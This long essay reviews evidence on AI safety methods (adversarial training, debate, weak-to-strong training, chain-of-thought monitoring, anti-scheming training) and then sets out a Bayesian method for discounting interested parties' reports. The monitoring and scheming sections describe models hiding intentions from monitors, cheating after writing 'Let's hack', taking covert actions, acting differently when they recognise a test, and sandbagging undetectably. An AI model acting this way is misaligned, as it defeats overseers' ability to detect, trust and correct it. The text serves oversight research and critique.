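*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) reported that filtering a language model's sentences cut the rate at which they described injuries from about 2.4% to 0.003%. But the classifier used for this result had received no adversarial training. Much of the gain came from a very strict threshold, which accepted a sentence only if the estimated probability of injury was below about 0.2%. The system rejected more than half of the proposed sentences, although readers liked the remaining ones almost as much as unfiltered ones.

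With adversarial training the rate was 0.002%. The difference means little, because each classifier missed just two of the 2,447 injurious sentences in the test. Adversarial training did help against deliberate attacks, increasing the time contractors using the tool needed to find each failure from 13 minutes to 26.

Redwood's announcement described the work as progress towards techniques that might substantially reduce the chance of deceptive alignment, in which an AI system only pretends to share its developers' goals. The 13 extra minutes are thin evidence for such a large claim. When a reader asked in the comments whether the project had worked, a member of the team replied that he had hoped for more.

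Another reader questioned the announcement's cost comparison, which said the tool found failures about a thousand times more cheaply than random sampling, at $8 each instead of $10,000. The obvious baseline was a person looking for failures without the tool. The paper reported a tenfold advantage over that baseline, but this figure came from one contractor, who found a single failure in three and a half hours without the tool. Redwood found a twofold advantage when it ran a larger comparison.

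The follow-up reported that, at the ordinary cut-off of 50%, the classifier classified more than 99% of a held-out set of the contractors' tool-assisted sentences as harmless, although people had labelled most such sentences injurious. A team member also spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies. The classifier put the probability of injury at 0.10%, low enough to pass even the strict threshold.

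Redwood said it regretted giving a misleading impression, added a note to the original announcement, and attributed its change of mind to hindsight. Criticism probably contributed, since readers had raised the main objection under the first post, but Redwood's extra experiments made the case much stronger.

Redwood corrected its account of the result but did not change its research agenda. It still called adversarial training one of the most promising approaches, and declined to describe the project as a proper negative result. It blamed small models, training examples that were mostly borderline, and having updated the classifier only once while collecting the final set of attacks. These explanations are reasonable and later experiments could test them, but supporters of almost any failed method could produce a similar list.

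### Debate

Redwood could find its own mistake because anyone can recognise an exploding eye as an injury. Scalable oversight is for tasks where failures are harder for people to recognise.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, all then at OpenAI, proposed debate between AI systems in 2018. Suppose one AI claims that a 10,000-line program contains no backdoor, and the human judge has no time to read it all. A second AI replies that a particular line disables a password check. The two then take turns disputing one step of each other's last argument until the judge has only a line or two to examine. In theory, if both AIs argue perfectly, the judge can settle questions far too hard for a person to check alone.

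"AI Safety via Debate" reports a main experiment that used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple classifier that saw only six pixels of each picture. Its accuracy was 59.4% with random pixels and 88.9% when an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing them. The debaters could choose which pixels to show but could not fake them.

In 2020, two proponents of debate, Christiano and Beth Barnes (who later founded METR), reported a serious weakness in it. They found that a dishonest debater could build a long argument with a flaw that neither side could find. The honest debater might know that the conclusion was false but be unable to point to a specific faulty step. A judge could not tell such an argument from a sound one of the same length.

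Other groups tested debate on people, and the results depended heavily on the task. In 2022, researchers at New York University gave people hard reading-comprehension questions along with arguments for competing answers, and found that the arguments did not make the readers more accurate. In 2023, a team at the same university let the debaters read a whole story while the judge saw only the passages they quoted. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate, and 74% of the time after hearing from a single expert who might have been arguing for the wrong one.

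In 2024 Google DeepMind, which was itself working on debate, tested debate on a wider range of tasks, with AI models in every role. Debate did better than a single adviser on all of them. It also did better than having the judge answer without help when the judge could not see the text the question was about, but results were mixed in subjects such as mathematics, where the judge had all the information.

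When a judge lacks information, a debater can easily supply it by quoting the missing sentence. But future systems will probably be ahead of their judges mainly in skill, and the evidence that debate works in that case is weaker. In the 2025 comparison of four oversight games, debate failed more often as the gap in skill grew.

### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

People who supervise a system more capable than they are will sometimes mark its correct answers wrong. In December 2023, OpenAI's Superalignment team asked whether such a system would learn to repeat its supervisors' mistakes. The team had no superhuman model to test, so it used a small model to supervise a large one. The small model labelled a set of examples, making many errors, and the team trained the large model on those labels, a method that became known as weak-to-strong training.

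The team measured success by comparing the student with its supervisor and with a ceiling, the score that the large model reaches after training on correct labels:

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 84%, the student has recovered 24 of the 30 points, or 80%.

On standard language tasks, the team got close to that figure with a GPT-2-level supervisor and GPT-4 as the student, by changing the training so that GPT-4 could keep its own answer where it was confident. On another task, predicting which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer, the student usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap with plain training. This task matters more for safety because developers use such predictions as a training signal. OpenAI reported the weak result and warned in its summary that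 training on human feedback might work poorly for superhuman models without further research.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, reproduced the basic effect with open models in 2024. Large students again did better than the small models that had labelled their data. The group also tried several refinements, but none gave a consistent further improvement.

A harder problem is that both groups already knew the right answers, which let them calculate the ceiling. If no person can answer a question, there are no correct labels and no ceiling, so a developer could not tell a student model that had recovered 80% of the gap from one that had recovered 10%. OpenAI's team also pointed out that future models may imitate human mistakes much better than GPT-4 imitated a small model's. The team's results may therefore be too optimistic.

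### Reading a model's written reasoning

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argued for having automated monitors read a model's chain of thought. About 40 people signed it, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, so much of the field had a stake in the idea.

Their main argument is that a sufficiently difficult plan should leave a trace in the text a model writes. In most language models, information passes upwards through the layers as the model produces each word or word fragment, and it cannot return to an earlier layer. The model can use the result of a long calculation as the start of another only by writing something down and reading it back. So far, this text has mostly been in ordinary language. Models also tend to write out their reasoning when they don't need to, and some wrote "Let's hack" before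 cheating.

Korbak and colleagues claimed only that monitoring would be a useful extra layer of protection, and they described how it could fail:

- A model might write down the harmless part of its reasoning and leave out the rest.
- Some dangerous actions might need little reasoning.
- Further training might make the text drift away from readable English.
- New designs might let a model reason at length without writing.
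- A model that knows it has a reader might hide its intentions.

Proponents of monitoring models' reasoning asked developers to measure how readable that reasoning was and to publish the results in system cards. Unusually for this field, they said in advance what failure would look like and who should report it.

In an early study, OpenAI researchers followed two large models through training and concluded that it had not materially reduced how much the models' reasoning revealed to a monitor. That was true on average, but on some tasks that the models could do with less reasoning, their chains of thought got shorter during training and revealed less.

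In March 2026, Chen, McCarthy and colleagues, working with OpenAI, published *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, which tests whether models can control what they write while they think. The researchers gave models a problem along with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to think about genetics without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed such instructions only 5% of the time. A model that fails at this should also have trouble keeping a plan out of its reasoning.

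OpenAI announced the finding under the title *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* and promised to track the measure in future models. GPT-5.4 Thinking, the first of them, controlled its reasoning in 0.3% of cases when that reasoning was 10,000 characters long, up from 0.2% for an earlier model. The Decoder, in *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, took this to mean that better reasoning did not make models better at hiding it.

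Six months later, the Astra system card showed the reverse. OpenAI compared three of its models on chains of thought of similar length, between 750 and 1,250 tokens (words or word fragments). GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instructions 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. In one example, Astra had to avoid thinking about a trivia question, so it described sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the right answer. The March figure of 0.3% is a poor comparison because longer reasoning is harder to control, but the rise across these three models is very large.

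The March announcement was probably accurate about the models it covered. But it wrongly presented a temporary weakness of those models as good news for safety, when nobody had shown that the weakness would last.

OpenAI also directly tested how much a monitor can learn from Astra's reasoning. A monitor that read only the chain of thought learned less from Astra than from Sol at most reasoning lengths. Astra tends to write less, sometimes almost nothing, and on most tests the gap narrowed when it wrote more. The gap did not close on two tests. In one of them, a patient's stated opinion influenced Astra's answers to health questions, but its reasoning contained what looked like an independent medical justification. A monitor that saw both actions and reasoning also learned less from Astra than from Sol.

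In the card, OpenAI explains its favourable scores carefully, though a team that wanted a good headline could have left them unexplained. Astra scored better than Sol when the monitor saw only actions. OpenAI examined the cases behind the higher scores and found a real improvement in two sets of tests, but mistakes by the monitor in two others. In a further test, Astra was as willing as Sol to conceal a forbidden action but was worse at it.

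The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own tests, and OpenAI published the results in the card. Astra followed instructions about its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. Without writing anything down, Astra could solve competition mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. Some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate the 31-minute figure. The institute confirmed that Astra has the abilities that make monitoring harder. It had limited time and did not test whether Astra could evade a monitor, so it did not establish how much harder monitoring has become.

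The cause is disputed. OpenAI says it is fairly confident that it did not directly reward or punish the content of Astra's reasoning, and quite confident that the model's new design did not cause its greater control. It links the change to Astra's ability to do more without writing. *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026), a critical commentary on the card, argues that a gain in general ability cannot explain so large a drop. It also notes that the March paper found that reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful answers, made models worse at controlling their reasoning. Astra's control instead increased during that stage.

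If OpenAI is right, it did nothing in particular to damage the method. That explanation is more comfortable for the company but worse for the method, because every more capable model would then be harder to monitor. The critic makes the same point and would prefer OpenAI to be at fault, since OpenAI could then fix the problem.

Astra's design worries outside researchers. It uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers more than once before writing a word, so the model can take more steps without writing them out. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) says several safety experts were less concerned about Astra itself than about the precedent. They expected other companies to take the technique further, until nobody could read any of a model's reasoning. Korbak and colleagues had listed this danger a year earlier.

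OpenAI's report on Astra deserves more trust than its March announcement because it disclosed a problem against the company's interests. OpenAI relies on this kind of monitoring, and it said the monitoring had become less reliable on the same day it had a product to launch. The report may still understate the problem. OpenAI writes that it would lose confidence in its monitors if the trend continued, whereas *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that it should already have lost much of that confidence. OpenAI also writes that it probably could not reliably detect Astra secretly doing badly on a test on purpose.

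The loss also affects other results in the card. In the replayed coding tasks, where Astra received about 47% as many serious flags as Sol, OpenAI identified misbehaviour partly by reading the models' reasoning. If the monitor was less than about 47% as likely to catch misbehaviour by Astra as by Sol, Astra misbehaved more often. Nothing suggests the gap in detection is that large, and Astra also did better in tests that count only actions. But the card gives no detection rate for these tasks, so a reader cannot rule out a gap of that size.

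### Anti-scheming training and tests that a model recognises

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research published a study of training intended to reduce scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that a system's developers do not share. The training gave models a short list of principles against deception and taught them to reason about those principles before acting. The researchers counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts something important.

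After training, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 model and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the smaller o4-mini. These figures are averages over 26 tests that differed from the training tasks, so the improvement was not limited to the tasks used in training. Apollo is separate from OpenAI but co-wrote the study, so this was not an independent test.

The models often mentioned in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and did so more often after the training. The researchers edited the reasoning to check whether this affected behaviour. The models took fewer covert actions when the reasoning mentioned a test and more when the researchers removed such mentions. The researchers concluded that recognising the tests might account for part of the improvement.

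A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model recognises a share *a* of its tests:

measured rate = *a* × (rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − *a*) × (rate when it does not)

If the trained o3 recognised 90% of the tests and behaved perfectly in those, a measured rate of 0.4% would mean a rate of 4% in the tests it did not recognise. If it recognised half, that rate would be 0.8%. Either would be a great improvement on the untrained model's 13%, but that figure may also be too low, because the untrained model recognised some tests too. The study cannot establish what share of the tests a model recognised, since a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

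The researchers could investigate the problem only because they could read and edit the models' reasoning. Astra makes that harder. At one of its high reasoning settings, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of Apollo's samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. A model that writes less about its thoughts could also mention its suspicions less, so a future fall in this figure would not necessarily mean that the model suspected evaluation less often.

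More realistic tests are the obvious remedy. In the replayed coding tasks, OpenAI asked Sol to tell real sessions from simulated ones. Sol mistook the simulated session for the real one 42.6% of the time, when 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart. OpenAI regards this as a better guide to realism than the models' own remarks. But Astra might notice flaws that Sol misses. When Astra did the replayed tasks, 9.6% of the reasoning mentioned a test, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from a mixture of models.

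Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. In the UK institute's hacking tests, Astra may have attacked outside targets only because it had worked out that they were simulated. The institute was not fully reassured by this, because in earlier incidents other developers' models had attacked real systems after wrongly deciding they were fake.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that more tests of the same kind cannot prove that a model has no hidden goal, because a model that hides a goal throughout a test leaves the same record as one that never had it. They accept that behavioural tests are often good enough for narrower claims, such as limits on bias or whether a model has a certain ability.

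Seth and Sankarapu recommend giving evaluators access to models' internal activity as a partial solution. They cite a study in which linear probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers with a 1% false alarm rate. But probes need labelled examples, which nobody would have for an unknown goal, and Seth and Sankarapu themselves say that interpretability is not yet mature enough to close the gap alone.

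Companies are also beginning to use AI systems to do safety research, and judging the results again depends on the baseline. Anthropic's August 2026 study of automated alignment researchers covered ten target failures and used 28 human researchers for comparison. People and AI agents differ in how long they work, how much computing power they use and how many ideas they can try, so comparing their results measures those differences as well as skill. With only ten failures, one side would come out ahead on at least seven about a third of the time even if the two were equally good. Anthropic also sells the kind of system that such a study evaluates, so it would benefit commercially from a good result for the AI.

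### The evidence for each method

The last column gives the highest of the four levels of claim that the evidence supports.

| Claim | Who tested it | Later evidence | Highest level supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training can make a filter extremely reliable | Redwood | Attacks took twice as long, but Ziegler and colleagues got nearly all the reliability on ordinary text without it, and Redwood later found a gross failure in 40 minutes | Has an effect |
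| Debate helps a weak judge supervise a stronger system | OpenAI, then New York University and Google DeepMind | Helps when the judge cannot see the relevant text; mixed results when the judge can | Holds up in tests by others, on tasks with hidden text |
| A strong model can learn more than its weak supervisor knows | OpenAI, then EleutherAI | Others reproduced the basic effect; OpenAI found it small for predicting human preferences | Holds up in tests by others, for the basic effect only |
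| A model's written reasoning reveals misbehaviour | OpenAI and others; the UK institute tested related abilities | Often reveals more than actions alone, but OpenAI found it less revealing in Astra | Beats simpler methods, on some of the developer's tests |
| Anti-scheming training reduces covert actions | OpenAI with Apollo | Large drop on unfamiliar tests, part of which may come from recognising them | Has an effect |

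## How far to discount a proponent's report

Some self-reports about safety methods have held up in later tests, while others have shrunk or collapsed. A reader usually has to decide how much to believe before anyone has run those tests. Probability theory gives a rule for this:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.25. The prior odds are the reader's odds before seeing the report, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the report is if the method works than if it does not. A ratio of 16 is strong evidence, while a ratio of 1 leaves the reader's odds unchanged because the report was equally likely either way. Discounting a report means lowering its ratio because of who produced it and how.

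### The same pass from one test or from twenty

Suppose an outsider gives the backdoor monitor a 20% chance of working, meaning that it beats a well-tuned code reader on unfamiliar models. A monitor that works passes any one test 80% of the time, and one that doesn't work passes 5% of the time by luck. The team announces a single test in advance, runs it and reports a pass. The likelihood ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.05 = 16, so the outsider's odds that the monitor works rise from 0.25 to 4, or a probability of 80%.

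Now suppose the team quietly ran five tests and would have published a paper if the monitor passed any of them. A working monitor passes at least one test in five 99.97% of the time (1 − 0.2⁵), and a useless one does so 22.6% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). The paper may look the same as before, but the ratio is now 4.4, so the outsider should give the monitor only a 52% chance of working.

| Tests run, best one reported | Working monitor gets a pass | Useless monitor gets a pass | Likelihood ratio | Chance that it works |
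|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 5% | 16 | 80% |
| 2 | 96% | 10% | 9.8 | 71% |
| 5 | nearly 100% | 23% | 4.4 | 52% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 40% | 2.5 | 38% |
| 20 | nearly 100% | 64% | 1.6 | 28% |

Extra tests barely help a working monitor, since it would probably have passed the first one. They mostly help useless monitors get into print.

The outsider would learn far more if the team published all five results. If the monitor passed one test and failed four, the likelihood ratio is 0.03 and the chance that it works falls below 1%. If it passed four and failed one, the ratio is nearly 14,000. A working monitor passes four tests in five on average, so a team with a good monitor has good reason to publish the full set, while a team with a single pass has a strong reason to publish only that result.

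These figures assume that the monitor either works or doesn't, that luck in one test is independent of luck in the others, that the team reports accurately, and that it would run the same number of tests whether or not the monitor works. If all five tests used the same planted backdoors, they would tend to pass or fail together. The extra four would then give a useless monitor fewer new chances to pass by luck, so the discount should be smaller.

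A reader seldom knows how many tests a team ran. If one and twenty seem equally likely, a reported pass has a likelihood ratio of 2.6, and the monitor has a 39% chance of working. The chance would be 80% if the reader knew the team ran one test and 28% if the reader knew it ran twenty. The 39% is well below the midpoint of 54% because a team that ran twenty tests was much more likely to have a pass to report, so seeing the pass raises the chance that there were twenty tests from 50% to 78%.

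A weak baseline also justifies a discount, even when there are no hidden tests. Suppose the team runs just one test but compares the monitor with a barely tuned code reader. A working monitor might then pass 95% of the time and a useless one 40%. A pass would be about 2.4 times as likely from a working monitor as from a useless one, which is about the same ratio as for the best of ten fair tests.

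### When no result appears

The absence of a published result can also be evidence. Suppose the team announced one test of its monitor, and everyone knows that the team ran the test and would publish only a pass. If no result appears, the monitor must have failed the test. A working monitor fails it 20% of the time and a useless one 95% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 0.20 ÷ 0.95 = 0.21. The chance that the monitor works falls from 20% to 5%.

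The evidence is much weaker if the outsider does not know whether the team ran the test. If there is an even chance that it did, the ratio is 0.62 and the monitor still has a 13% chance of working. If there is only a one in ten chance, the monitor has a 19% chance of working, hardly lower than before. A team therefore loses little credibility by hiding a failure if outsiders do not know which tests it ran.

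A team's silence about a result is also a sign of failure only if it lasts long enough. The team may still be writing up the result, or its employer may be holding back a favourable paper to protect a trade secret. A reader who expects a result by a particular date can at least avoid treating every slow paper as a failure.

### Why interested parties sometimes reveal everything

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) studies when sellers voluntarily reveal bad news about their products, using the example of a seller with a closed box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller may be vague or say nothing, but cannot lie, because buyers can count the apples later. If the seller promises "at least six", buyers conclude that the box holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven. If the seller says nothing,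 they assume the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the true number, even with no competitors and no hope of repeat business.

Safety teams could in principle face the same pressure to disclose how many tests they ran. Readers would assume that any team that didn't give a number had run many. A team that had run one test would therefore report it, a team that had run two would then do the same to avoid being mistaken for one that had run more, and so on until only the teams with the most tests stayed silent.

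Readers cannot count the tests a team never mentioned. The team can prove that it ran a particular test, but it can hardly prove that it ran no others unless it announced its plans first. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) models a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but not misreport them. If buyers can detect that he is withholding something, and communication costs nothing, they assume the worst, so he does best to reveal everything. In another version of the model, he reports the data most favourable to his case and withholds the rest.

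The theory also requires claims specific enough to check. Grossman points out that a patient can verify a doctor's stated class rank or number of malpractice suits. "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" is not easy to verify, because it leaves open what "best" means. OpenAI's claim to have the most aligned model is hard to verify for the same reason.

Full disclosure can also fail when silence has an innocent explanation. Duke University's lecture slides *Disclosure models* (2025) explain that people cannot assume the worst about a silent manager if disclosure has drawbacks or the manager may have no news. Publishing a safety result takes time and may help attackers or competitors, so a team with a moderately good result might reasonably decide not to publish it.

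Silence can even be a sign of quality. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018) describes research finding that top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and middling schools the most likely. The restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings did not disclose them either. A research group with a very strong reputation might likewise not bother to publish a routine test that a lesser-known group would advertise.

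Finally, readers have to be sceptical enough. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) found that people in a simple experimental game disclosed private information when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. Many recipients were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. Readers of safety papers get little such feedback, since outside tests are rare and may take years.

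Grossman also considers products whose quality is too hard to describe or check but whose breakdowns are easy to see. A seller can then offer a warranty, and buyers will distrust anyone who offers less than a full one. An AI company could promise to compensate customers for every backdoor its monitor missed. This might work for small failures that customers notice, but it would be little use against a backdoor that nobody traced to the product or a disaster too large for the company to pay for.

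### Several reports from the same team or funder

If the team passes two independent tests and hides nothing, the ratios multiply to 16 × 16 = 256, and the monitor has a 98% chance of working. If the second paper only describes the first test again, the chance stays at 80%.

Most pairs of papers from one team are only partly independent. Suppose the second test reuses the first one's planted backdoors, so that it has a 50% chance of automatically repeating the first result and a 50% chance of being a fresh test. After a first pass, a working monitor passes again 90% of the time and a useless one 52.5%. A second pass is therefore only 1.7 times as likely with a working monitor as with a useless one, which raises the chance that the monitor works from 80% to 87%.

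In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman uses the same mathematics to ask how much evidence agreement among experts provides. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, but a listener who has heard the guru learns nothing more from them. Someone who agrees with the guru only 40% of the time, whether the guru is right or wrong, also adds nothing. A second person's agreement adds evidence only if that person is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

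Goldman describes two ways this can happen. The second person may have reached the conclusion separately, for example through another experiment, or may have started from the first person's argument, looked for flaws and been prepared to reject it. A foundation meets neither condition if it funds the monitor because a larger foundation does. It meets the second if its staff examined the data and might have said no, even if they began with the larger foundation's recommendation.

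### When researchers report their own failures

US courts sometimes admit a second-hand statement because it was against the speaker's own interests. They reason that people seldom say such things unless they believe them. A researcher's unfavourable report on their own work usually deserves extra weight for a similar reason.

Suppose the team publishes every pass but only three in ten of its failures. A single announced test then leads to a published failure 6% of the time if the monitor works and 28.5% of the time if it does not. The ratio is 0.21, the same as if the team published everything, so selective reporting makes published failures rarer but no less informative.

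Motivated reasoning can make reports of failure more informative. Because the team looks hardest for bugs after a failure, it will find some of the cases in which a mistake made a good monitor look bad. If this removes half of a working monitor's failures and none of a useless one's, the team becomes only 0.11 times as likely to report a failure for a working monitor as for a useless one. A reported failure then lowers the chance that the monitor works from 20% to under 3%.

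An admission deserves the extra weight only if making it is against the proponent's interest. Nearly every alignment paper in Navaie's sample discussed its limitations, which Navaie calls a deliberately low bar, so a reader can learn little from the presence of such a section. A separate audit found that almost none of the papers gave a structured account of their uncertainties or put numbers on the remaining risk.

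Some admissions benefit the researchers who make them. A warning about a model can also advertise its power, and a small confession can make a larger claim in the same paper more believable. Readers should therefore ask what the researchers would have gained by keeping quiet. Some of the DeepMind researchers who reported unfavorable results for sparse autoencoders had helped develop them, so they had a reason to keep quiet, which makes their report more credible.

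A team that has published its failures may also deserve a smaller discount on its next reported success. Its record suggests that it leaves fewer tests unreported, so that success is less likely to be the best result picked from many tests.

### Choosing between experts who disagree

The calculations so far need numbers that a newcomer to the field may not have. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that can help a novice decide which of two experts to trust:

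- the arguments each makes for their own view and against the other's
- whether other experts agree
- how other experts rate them, including through formal qualifications
- their interests and biases
- their track records

A novice often lacks the expertise to judge the arguments directly, but can sometimes see that one side answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. If a critic writes that the monitor's builders barely tuned the code reader, and the builders reply with results from a carefully tuned one, their reply is a good sign even to someone who cannot follow the details. Goldman warns against relying on how quickly and smoothly someone answers, since a skilled debater can do both without knowing more.

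Supporters add little evidence if they would agree with whatever the proponent said, as a guru's followers would. Qualifications have a similar problem, since experts grant them largely to people who share their methods and basic beliefs. Goldman also warns that a whole field may exaggerate its evidence to outsiders when it competes for money. If everyone who could rate the monitor team depends on the same enthusiasm for interpretability, their praise is weak evidence that monitors work.

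An expert's interests are often easier to discover than anything else about them. Goldman thinks that if two experts disagree and only one shows signs of bias, a novice with no other evidence should trust the other. He cites a study of reports on cancer drugs in which 38% of those sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

Track records may be the best guide. Goldman argues that a novice can sometimes judge them, because some questions that are hard to answer in advance become easy later. In 2000, few people could have said whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to tell.

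Safety researchers could make more predictions of this kind. A journalist could check a prediction such as "Our monitor will catch at least 80% of the backdoors an outside group writes next year." Supporters of reading models' written reasoning came close to making such a prediction when they listed in advance how the method might fail. But a track record on small models is weaker evidence about much more capable ones, and we can't rely on learning from repeated mistakes when those mistakes could be catastrophic.

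Some philosophers doubt that this approach works at all. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that novices, who have little hope of settling a technical question themselves, should also stop trying to pick the right expert. This is reasonable advice for a curious reader, who can remain undecided, but a funder or regulator has to act, and refusing to choose may leave the decision to the company's own judgement. The likelihood ratio can also represent very weak evidence. A ratio of 1.6 moves the outsider from 20% to only 28%, which is close to suspending judgement.

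### Objections to discounting by source

Discounting a report gives it less weight without treating its claim as false, so it avoids the fallacy of rejecting a claim because of its source. Even when researchers report only the best of twenty tests, the result makes it slightly more likely that the monitor works. The researchers' stake matters only because it makes hidden tests, weak baselines and generous judgements more likely. If a rich company and a disinterested professor each announce one fair test in advance and publish the result, their reports deserve the same ratio of 16. The builders' motives hardly matter once outsiders can run the monitor themselves.

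Proponents have usually seen dozens of their methods' failures and know which ones are serious, but this inside knowledge helps readers only if it affects what proponents publish. Suppose insiders have a test that a working monitor passes 95% of the time and a useless one passes 1% of the time. If they announce success after every pass and after half of the failures, an announcement is only about 1.9 times as likely when the monitor works as when it is useless. If an outsider uses a cruder test, with pass rates of 60% and 20%, but always reports the result, a reported pass is three times as likely when the monitor works as when it is useless.

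Expertise may not protect insiders from bias. Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, based on experimental evidence, that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices. In Grossman's theory, superior knowledge also makes silence more suspicious. A company that obviously knows its monitor's failure rate, and could publish it with no effort or expense, raises more suspicion by omitting it than a company that may never have measured it.

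Critics have interests too. Refuting a famous result brings attention, and critics with a rival research agenda may be competing for the same grants. A critic can also leave tests unreported. If a critic runs five tests of a monitor and publishes any failure, a working monitor will fail at least one test 67% of the time, and a useless one almost always will. The published failure therefore lowers the chance that the monitor works from 20% to only 14%, whereas a failure on a single test announced in advance would lower it to 5%.

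Hearing from both sides does not necessarily solve this. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) found that competition between interested parties is not generally enough to bring out all the relevant facts when the decision-maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed, though it can help if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. But in the model from *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, a decision-maker may do better with one biased expert than with several, even if the others are biased in the opposite direction, partly because experts may put less effort into gathering evidence when they expect others to gather it.

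In *Living with Ignorance*, Guerrero asks what to do when all the experts may be biased, or when nobody knows which ones are, and suggests that this is usually the case. One answer is to prefer evidence that does not depend on trusting anyone, such as the exploding-eye passage that got past Redwood's classifier. If the claim was that the classifier would reliably stop such passages, it does not matter what motivated the person who wrote this one or how many attempts they made. Motives and the number of attempts matter much more for a claim about averages, such as that the code reader beats the monitor, because a critic can choose the cases.

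A blanket discount would also remove the reward for candour. If readers assumed that every proponent had run twenty tests, a team that announced one test and passed it would get the same 28% as a team that hid nineteen, so it would have no reason to announce its test. Some teams might exaggerate more to offset the discount they expected, as advisers did in the experiment with the jar of coins. Readers who instead give 80% to the documented test and 39% to the undocumented one give honest teams a reason to document their work.

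### Setting the discount

A reader can set the discount for a particular report in four steps.

1. Decide which level of claim the evidence addresses, and credit the report only at that level. Suppose a reader is 80% sure that the monitor has an effect and gives each higher level an even chance if the one below it holds. The chance that the monitor reduces risk from frontier models is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 10%, without any suspicion of the team.

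2. Estimate how many choices the team could have made out of sight. These include unreported tests, rejected versions of the method and the effort that went into the baseline. For each, ask how much more easily a useless method could have produced the published result.

3. Use the team's stake to fill the remaining gaps. If a team does not say how many tests it ran, a reader might assume more when a product launch or a long-held reputation depended on the answer. Studies of drug sponsors and committed psychotherapists give good reason to do this. But a reader who has already allowed for hidden tests because of the stake should not subtract more for the stake itself, which would count it twice.

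4. Add outside tests as separate evidence, allowing for ties between the testers and the team. An outside failure should lower confidence by the same rule that an outside pass raises it.

Suppose the monitor team works for the company selling the coding model, reports one pass and does not say how many tests it ran. The outsider thinks one test and twenty tests are equally likely, and so puts the chance that the monitor works at 39%. An unconnected group then announces a fair test of its own and publishes the result. A pass would raise the estimate to 91%, and a failure would lower it to 12%. This result matters far more than the accuracy of the outsider's first guess about hidden tests.

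All these probabilities are invented, but other fields have measured the share of published claims that survived a re-test. It was 22% for the image-classifier defences that Athalye and colleagues attacked, 30% for the comparisons that McGreivy and Hakim re-ran, and 55% for claims in the social and behavioural sciences. These claims had all been reported favourably to begin with, so a reader assessing a similar claim could use one of these figures in place of the whole calculation. But the figures differ widely, and the first two come from very small samples.

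To get a comparable figure for AI safety, someone would have to list proponents' claims before the results of later tests were known, then count how many passed. Navaie is extending the study of ten alignment papers to at least thirty, with a second person checking the judgements. The larger study will measure how often papers cite an independent check, but not how often their claims pass one.

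## Which outside checks justify a smaller discount

An outside check makes a claim more credible when it takes choices away from the people who want the claim to be true. If the company that sells the coding model invited a university group to test its backdoor monitor, but picked the planted backdoors itself, paid for the work and could block the paper, the university's involvement would add very little credibility. To judge a check, a reader can ask who designs the test, who controls access, who may publish and who pays. The table gives the usual answers and the highest of the four levels of claim that a good result could support.

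| Check | Designs the test | Controls access | May publish | Pays | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replication on an open model | Outsiders | Nobody | Outsiders | Outsiders | Holds up in tests by others |
| Test announced in advance | The team | The team | The team | The team | Beats simpler methods |
| Blind exercise | The organiser | The organiser | The organiser | The organiser | Beats simpler methods, or holds up if outsiders run it |
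| Cross-company testing | A rival | The developer | The rival | Each company | Holds up in tests by others |
| Government institute | The institute | The developer | The institute or developer | Taxpayers | Holds up in tests by others |
| Embedded evaluator or auditor | The evaluator, within an agreed scope | The developer | The evaluator, after redactions | Donors or the developer | Part of the case that it reduces risk |

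Outside testers' right to publish probably matters most. If a company commissions five tests and blocks publication of the failures, readers see only the successes, even if every tester was honest.

### Replication and tests announced in advance

Anyone can repeat an experiment on an open model without asking permission. EleutherAI did this for weak-to-strong training, and Neel Nanda did it for some of Anthropic's work on the Jacobian lens. These replications can show that an effect is not specific to one team or model, but frontier models may behave differently.

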